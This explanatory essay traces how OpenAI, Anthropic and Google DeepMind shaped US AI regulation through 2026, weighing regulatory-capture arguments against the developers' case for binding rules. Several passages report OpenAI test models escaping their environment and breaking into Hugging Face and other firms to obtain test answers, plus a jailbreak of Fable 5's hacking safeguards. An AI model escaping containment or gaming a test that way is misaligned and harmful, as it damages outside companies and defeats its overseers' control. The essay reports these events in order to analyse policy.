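# How leading AI developers shape regulation after an AI incident

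## Background: the 2026 incidents and the terms of the dispute

Governments often regulate a technology only after a public failure. In AI, the companies that understand the technology best are also the ones the rules would govern, so they have both knowledge that lawmakers need and a financial stake in how lawmakers use it. Critics have long suspected leading AI developers of using that position to hinder competitors. The events of 2026 gave critics and developers specific cases to argue about.

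In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, it published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), an essay by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. Lehane wrote that the window was open "for now" and that "we intend to use it." He wanted Congress to impose mandatory safety rules on a handful of the most advanced laboratories, including OpenAI. One can read this as a company facing up to a danger it has just demonstrated, or as a company that caused an accident and now offers to help write its industry's safety code.

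### Terms

An *incumbent* is a developer already at or near the AI frontier with large revenue; in 2026 that chiefly means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or shows a dangerous ability, and which draws public or government attention. The Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of a model with alarming hacking skills also counts, although Anthropic was reporting an ability rather than an attack. A *policy window* is a short period in which public attention makes a new law or rule possible, like the one Lehane saw in September.

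*Regulatory capture* is a policy outcome that serves a regulated industry against the public interest and results from that industry's influence. A testing law that made nobody safer would be capture if Congress passed it because large developers had lobbied for a burden their smaller rivals couldn't carry. A rule that a company requests and profits from isn't capture if it also serves the public, and neither is a foolish rule that legislators came up with on their own.

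*Entrenchment* is a lasting rise in the cost or difficulty of competing with the leading firms. If every developer had to buy the same ten-million-dollar audit, the expense would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but might force a startup to close. Entrenchment can happen without bad intent, and even a worthwhile safety rule can entrench the leaders. This is one reason the two sides of this dispute often fail to address each other's arguments.

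*Licensing* means that a developer may not train or release a model without prior government approval. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026, would require such approval for the release of advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A *compute rule* applies once training uses a set amount of computing power, or controls who may obtain advanced chips. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

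An *open-weights model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which its developer cannot recall after release. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to fend off the July attack, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor what they do with it or cut them off.

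*Preemption* occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, two members of the House circulated a draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption mattered because by September California, New York and Illinois had all enacted safety laws for frontier AI (the most capable models), while Congress had enacted none.

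### From Mythos to the Fable directive

Donald Trump began his second term by rescinding the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and his officials spent the following year taking apart the rest of Biden's AI safety policy. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* dates the administration's turn toward gatekeeping to that announcement.

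By 5 May the Commerce Department had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as a sharp change of approach. People at top AI companies said they were cooperating with a wider White House effort. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". The sources are anonymous, so the remark is weak evidence. Still, it describes companies trying to avoid heavy rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were seeking such rules that spring.

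On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security, which appears in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It told federal agencies to harden their networks against AI-powered attacks and to build a classified process for evaluating frontier models' hacking capabilities. It also set up voluntary testing, in which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get the model early to shore up critical infrastructure. These reviews are optional and take place before the release to partners, but some press accounts made them sound stronger. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), for example, reported that Trump had ordered federal reviews before public release. The order's section on testing ends with a disclaimer that nothing in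 it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models.

The industry was divided over the order. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed an earlier draft with a longer testing period. OpenAI reportedly supported the order. One would expect a leader to be in favour and two challengers to be against if government testing helped the leaders, but also if OpenAI were more worried about its models than Musk and Zuckerberg were about theirs. The reporting on who opposed what is also second-hand.

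On 4 June, two days after the order, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI development. By 12 June, two of its models were offline.

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying system. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and Mythos 5 to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted. On 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality, and left its other models running.

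The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. According to Kahn and Forlini, Amazon had found one. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a shared scale for grading how serious a jailbreak is.

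Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The case complicates the question of who gains from AI rules, because the directive hit Anthropic, an incumbent that had been asking for more government involvement. But Anthropic also gained a role in designing the criteria officials might use to judge later jailbreaks, including jailbreaks of its competitors' models.

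OpenAI's experience was similar but milder. OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it made the model widely available on 9 July after talks about safeguards. The administration denied running a licensing system in practice. No statute required anyone's approval, and the June order disclaimed any such requirement. Still, by mid-July two of the three main incumbents had withdrawn or delayed a model because the government told or asked them to.

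### The Hugging Face disclosures

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. On 20 July OpenAI described a separate episode, in which it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The next day OpenAI said that the agent that broke into Hugging Face was its own.

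Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a test of hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards off. They left the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets on its platform, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

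Along with Hugging Face, the victims included at least one other outside company, Modal Labs, according to Axios. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also got into a small number of accounts on other services, but said it had found nothing else as severe. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that by early August Anthropic, too, had disclosed that its tools had breached other companies' security.

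Kahn and Forlini, writing the day after the disclosure, noted that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had called for more regulation. The calls came from outsiders such as Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who demanded mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thought the break-in might not lead to regulation on its own but would matter more because it came so soon after Mythos.

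The White House continued to pursue voluntary testing. Its cybersecurity officials had reportedly finished the outline of a testing framework by 3 August and planned to review it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The details were still not public in mid-September, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right asked the administration to publish them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. Officials have good reasons to consult the companies whose models they will test, but showing those companies the framework while withholding it from the public invites suspicion of regulatory capture, whatever the framework contains.

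### The two House bills

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act, which would set national requirements for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the FRONTIER Act would apply only to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

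The break-in produced neither bill, although the timing makes it look as if it did. The posted draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, as Virtualization & Cloud Review pointed out, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The FRONTIER Act is older still. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), described it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. A discussion draft of that measure, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 2 June and opens with a title on governing frontier AI. It also contains the three-year preemption of state laws.

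Between June and July, the sponsors narrowed the draft's preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal framework itself addresses, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. Rep. Lori Trahan's office has stressed this change, which was unrelated to escaped models. It won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the broader version.

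Supporters of new legislation used the break-in to argue for it. Lieu and Moran cited it when they announced their bill. At the launch of the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted a supporter who pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week". In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, pushed for a September committee session to amend and vote on the bill, and wanted new language on containing models because of the incident, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

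Incidents played some part in creating the bills. Both drafts came after Mythos, and Lieu has cited the Fable directive as a reason to legislate. Lieu argued that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The policy window therefore probably opened in April, and the July break-in widened it. Much of the text that Congress was considering in August existed before the break-in became public, which matters for any claim that a developer exploited the break-in.

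### September to December

On 3 September five state legislators, the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called the summer's events a "warning shot" and asked the frontier laboratories to agree at once on a framework for pacing AI development that independent third parties could verify. They said this should not replace action by governments. But they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so these elected officials invited the leading developers to set terms among themselves.

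Lehane's essay followed on 9 September. The same day, LaCasse reported, OpenAI wrote to several congressional offices urging them to pass AI safety legislation. Congress also had other reasons to act. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and people close to the talks said the main reason was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Senator Josh Hawley was planning an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. It is therefore hard to attribute any particular proposal to one incident or to one company's lobbying.

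Congress passed no AI legislation in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as "elusive" and reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 29 September, top AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with Trump, who had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month. California enacted binding measures in September, including bills on independent assessors and AI auditors that OpenAI had endorsed.

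By early December neither House bill had become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it still there in September. Trahan then produced a revised version. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that Obernolte, who had led the original, was still talking with Trahan but had not formally joined the new bill, and that it no longer had a Republican sponsor. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the official entry for H.R. 9917, records the bill's introduction on 23 July and no later step. The two-year Congress ends in early January 2027, when any bill it has not passed lapses and must be reintroduced.

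The debate had moved on from both July texts. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills: the revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, whereas the leading bipartisan draft in June had proposed to displace state laws for three years. The White House had also taken a harder line. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

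### Four positions

Most observers hold some version of one of four views about what the leading developers are doing. Sacks and others accuse incumbents of playing up the dangers of AI to obtain complicated rules that only they can afford to follow. The leading developers answer that the dangers are real, that voluntary promises no longer suffice, and that Congress can bind the few companies at the frontier without burdening anyone else. A third group, which includes the critics of OpenAI in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), thinks the talk of strict rules distracts from how AI companies mostly use their influence, which is to weaken, delay or block regulation. Rivals and open-source advocates such as Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, hold that safety depends on broad access to AI, and that restrictions on open models would disarm defenders and leave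 a few closed companies in control of the technology.

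## The charge that leading developers use incidents to shut out rivals

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Economists have made the same argument about railways, airlines and oil refiners for more than fifty years. It is stronger than it first sounds because it can be true even if the danger is real and nobody conspired.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's coalition

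The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the argument its best-known form. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly to its advantage. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

Companies have good reason to want a government's help, because it can lawfully coerce people and they cannot. Stigler noticed that powerful industries usually don't seek cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will instead try to control who may enter it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies had also fallen for decades while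 the freight they carried grew immensely.

Stigler also studied the limits that every state put on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, even though a truck wears out the road equally in both cases. Across the country, though, Stigler found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators also cared about the roads.

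Stigler's theory leaves open why voters would put up with such rules. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983). As a government economist in the 1970s, he had expected companies to fight costly regulations, but found that some were afraid he would get rid of them. He compared the situation to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because the laws shut their legal competitors one day a week. Yandle thought the most successful ventures of this kind occur where there is an "overarching public concern" to address.

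The two groups want slightly different things. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle (1999) pointed out that a bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but never a ban on drinking it. He therefore thought the details of a rule reveal the bootleggers' influence. The 1977 Clean Air Act made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers, even if the plant burned clean coal. Both the producers of dirty eastern coal and most environmental groups celebrated.

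In the AI version, the Baptists are the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are the incumbents. The campaigners can be sincere, and so can the incumbents' executives, who may believe that a rule will prevent disaster and also notice that it will hurt a competitor.

### What an incident adds

A company that asks for tough rules on its own industry before an accident invites suspicion. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, concern about escaped models no longer looked like marketing. But legislators who fear AI still have to choose between licensing, audits, legal liability and limits on open weights. Most voters would accept any of these as a response, though the choice could decide which companies stay in business.

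Legislators who act quickly have few people to ask for advice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has said that established companies often write AI regulation. The institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes his view that public anxiety pushes lawmakers toward rules, and that they then turn to the firms they mean to regulate because they lack expertise.

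The law stays in place after the public's fear fades. Yandle expected this, because the groups that used political effort to get a rule will defend it. Companies that opposed a rule may also come to like it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist W. Kip Viscusi on limits to cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because newcomers would have to bear the same cost. Carpenter and Moss don't accept this as proof. American laws are hard to change for many reasons, and a rule may also last because the public likes it.

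2026 only partly fits this pattern. The fear was clear, but there is less evidence of haste. The sponsors of both July House bills had drafts before anyone outside knew about the break-in, and Congress passed nothing that autumn. As a result, there is not yet a federal law that could outlast the fear.

### The critics' versions

Sacks, who by July 2026 co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, directs this charge mainly at Anthropic. While still Trump's AI adviser, he said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", which a Washington Examiner commentary quoted with approval. In August he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*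 that Sacks predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap in competing with China. Sacks believes that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise.

The investor Gavin Baker made a more sensational claim on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's claim is a second-hand report of a private remark, and he did not name his sources.

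*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, gives more detail that can be checked. It criticizes an essay in which Amodei proposed that the major companies slow down together and let outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside their offices. Amodei also wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits, and thought the government could help the companies discuss a slowdown without breaking antitrust law. Sacks replied that the companies should "stop pretending" they needed antitrust law suspended to "form a cartel".

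Erickson's best point is that the essay did not mention product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products do. The fixed cost of an audit burdens the largest companies least, whereas liability grows with the harm. Yandle made nearly the same observation about pollution in 1999. He thought established firms preferred federal standards to the common law, under which unpredictable judges sometimes shut polluters down. A company that wanted only safety would have no obvious reason to favour audits over liability, except that an audit can catch a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, while a lawsuit comes afterwards.

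Erickson also concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the movement that demands its regulation, which in Yandle's terms would mean that the bootleggers are funding the Baptists. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress in September, had held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. The first three accounts to spread Coxon's announcement belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, another investor. But a rich person who sincerely feared AI might well fund safety groups and also invest in the laboratory that seemed most careful, so these links could exist without any intent to shut out rivals.

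Erickson's forecast is less convincing, because a size threshold exempts small models. He writes that if Congress required approval for models above a certain size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not. The companies at risk would be those trying to grow past the threshold and those with large open models, such as Meta, which Erickson names as the most exposed competitor.

Timothy Carney, a Washington Examiner columnist, thinks the word "capture" is too lenient on the companies. In *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (2026), he mocked the assumption that big business always wants to be left alone. A week later, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), he argued that big business doesn't need to capture the rules when it already has custody of them "as the father of the regulations". He called the result "regulatory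 robbery".

The distinction affects both the evidence to look for and the remedy. "Capture" suggests an agency that started out serving the public and later stopped, in which case one would look for evidence in how the agency behaves and try to protect its independence. If the companies originated the rules, the evidence would be in the drafting, and an honest agency would faithfully enforce a bad law. Carney is arguably closer than Sacks to Stigler, who wrote of industries "acquiring" regulation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article.

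Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, defends open models. Anthropic says it does not want to ban them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replies in his headline that it just wants to ban "everything that makes them good". One of his examples is distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In June Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had seen. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called distillation theft and raised the possibility of sanctions. Masnick regards distillation as a form of learning, and considers the complaint hypocritical from a company that paid authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books.

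Masnick's version barely depends on an accident. The American debate he describes flared up because a Chinese company released a good model.

### The July dispute over Chinese models

That model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its strong test results in mid-July set off a fight inside Silicon Valley, including accusations of a "duopoly", according to Jucan (2026), in *Strategia Chinei în AI provoacă dispute interne aprinse în Silicon Valley*. People argued over whether American companies should use Chinese models and whether officials should warn them against it. Dean Ball of OpenAI and Amodei both warned about cheap, powerful Chinese models and spoke of "dystopian" risks if they went unregulated. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, in *AI性價比遭中企輾壓 美巨頭聯手對抗* (2026), reported that analysts suspected OpenAI and Anthropic, both then preparing to go public, of trying to hold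 down competitors.

Sacks disagreed, saying that calling Chinese open models tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He added that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that once a model's weights are public, an American company can run it on its own machines without sending any data to China. He cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American companies that had built on an earlier Kimi model.

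Sacks noticed that a warning can keep a competitor out without any law, which Stigler's examples don't quite cover. If officials suggest that a model is stolen, a cautious company's lawyers may tell it to use something else. Such a barrier would take an incumbent very little effort, because nobody has to hold a hearing or win a vote.

The warnings could still be accurate. The evidence on distillation was disputed, and Masnick had spoken to several people who couldn't see how Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5, given how briefly it had been available. OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit the charge neatly either. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weights models, and OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, after their absence had become the focus of attention. They may never have opposed open models, or they may have signed out of embarrassment. Anthropic had still not signed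 when Masnick wrote on 29 July.

### What it would take to prove capture

All the critics at some point infer who is responsible for a regulation from who gains by it. Stigler recommended deducing a law's true purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss, two Harvard scholars, consider this inference the central mistake in the field. Every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

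One of Yandle's cases shows why a company's profit from a rule doesn't prove that the company helped bring it about. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed millions of acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser, which owned its own forests, earned 81% more in one quarter than a year earlier. Stronger evidence of Weyerhaeuser's involvement is that it employed biologists to look for owl habitat on other people's land.

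Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. This covers laws as well as their enforcement, so Carney's fathered rules would count. Anyone alleging capture should do the following:

- state what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
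- show that the industry acted with intent to produce the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

The critics have partly met the first requirement. Sacks thinks widely distributed AI and a lead over China serve the public best, and his prediction of long queues could turn out false. Erickson's preference for liability also gives him a benchmark. A complete account would also have to value the harm that testing might prevent, and Sacks and Amodei really disagree about that value.

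They have not met the second at the federal level, because Congress has enacted no such law. Trump's June order disclaimed licensing, and the Fable directive affected Anthropic itself. California did enact OpenAI-endorsed bills on auditors and assessors, but the endorsement does not show that the bills work against the public.

On the third, the critics can document many actions by the developers. Lehane announced that OpenAI intended to use the policy window, OpenAI wrote to congressional offices, and Anthropic wrote to the Senate about Alibaba. But the critics lack evidence that the developers intended to push policy away from the public interest, and mostly offer a motive instead. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed experts for Tom's Hardware about how legislation might become "a convenient way to control the AI market", and stressed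 that the big American laboratories were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weights models were reducing their commercial lead. The conflict of interest is real, but the warnings also came just after Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, so the timing fits honest alarm equally well.

Baker's story about Amodei comes closest to evidence of intent, but Anthropic denies the remark and Baker has no letter to prove it. Carpenter and Moss discuss a case where there is a letter. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the public while its supervision remained "almost entirely nominal", and that it would grow friendlier to railways with age. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter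 and Moss reply that even this letter shows only what one interested observer predicted.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss real cases. Erickson opens his column with the Civil Aeronautics Board as a plain example of capture. Carpenter and Moss agree that it is probably the best American case, but even there they find proof of the airlines' intent and action "elusive". It would also be unreasonable to require people who are trying to prevent a policy shift to show that it has already happened. Much of what Sacks and Erickson say is a forecast. Readers can judge it as Yandle suggested, by checking the bills for stricter terms for newcomers, exemptions for existing firms, or a required technology that the incumbents already own.

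By that test the evidence so far leans against them. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. But such exemptions also fit Stigler's theory, because he expected small firms to do better in politics than in the market. He pointed to the oil import quotas of 1959, which gave the smallest refiners 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. If the theory fits both exemptions for small firms and burdens on them, we can't use it to learn much about what Anthropic is trying to do.

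Even proof of capture would not settle what to do about it. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's work, accepts that a rule can favour large firms and still do good on balance. His examples, in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), include the requirement that drug companies prove new medicines safe and effective, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators. Carpenter and Moss call it weak capture when an industry has made a rule worse but the public is still better off than with no rule, and they suspect this is common. Kahn makes a similar point against Sacks, using restaurants as an example. Chains probably cope with food-safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would rather eat in uninspected ones. To justify having no AI regulator at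 all, Sacks would need to show that incumbents would corrupt one so badly that the public would be safer, or at least better off, without it.

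## The leading developers' case for binding rules

Between 10 June and 14 July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating the most powerful AI models. The three rivals disagreed about who should be in charge, but gave much the same reasons for regulation. They think that the models are becoming dangerous, that a company which slows down alone will only fall behind, and that the law can bind a few rich laboratories without affecting startups. Sacks would accept some of this, since he also thinks frontier AI is very powerful, but he concludes that nobody should centralise it.

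### Why the companies say they need rules

Amodei's argument is partly about timing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote on 10 June that Anthropic had expected dangerous models as early as 2023 and 2024, but couldn't tell what form the danger would take. A detailed law written then might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei thinks Mythos has made the danger from hacking clear. He thinks biological risks may come next, and models acting outside human control may follow soon after.

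Some of his colleagues are blunter. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The same week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed "for much longer". The alarm is probably sincere, since a company that invented a danger to look like the safe choice would hardly want its head of alignment science to announce that it had no plan.

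Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to executives who say they want to slow down, "It is their company. They could just stop." The companies answer that stopping alone would achieve very little. If Anthropic stopped training for six months while OpenAI and Google carried on, others would build dangerous models almost as soon, and Anthropic would lose customers. Every laboratory might prefer that they all slow down, but none would want to go first. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts explain the companies' appeals to government this way. The laboratories want a neutral party to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at once.

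An obvious weakness of this argument is that any company can use it to excuse carrying on, whatever it believes about the danger. Treasury Secretary Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries in September when he rejected a slowdown, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right about China, an American law can make American laboratories wait for each other, but only while their lead lasts.

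### Amodei's agency

Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes. He wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, with the power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day in its Advanced AI Framework.

The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish a summary of the results. An independent evaluator with access to the developer's best models and unredacted risk report would then publish a review.

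The agency could act if a developer failed to produce the required documents, if the evaluator was biased, unqualified, or given too little time or access, or if testing found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. It could seek fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to keep the agency from abusing these powers, such as requiring it to go to court for every penalty and forbidding it to act on its own opinion of a model's risk.

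Amodei wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Two days later the government issued its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to negotiate their return without an established procedure.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* summed up Amodei's plan as an agency that could block a model "from Day 1". Anthropic's own version is milder. The company told policymakers that they could begin with a lighter touch, and under its framework the agency could stop a release, but developers wouldn't need its permission for each one.

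### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July that the United States set up a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the new body's money, because large-scale testing takes a great deal of computing power and first-rate specialists. He told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority on the new body's board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open source (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

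The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The plan would then amount to licensing by a federally supervised private body, so it could end up stricter than Amodei's despite starting out less strict. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

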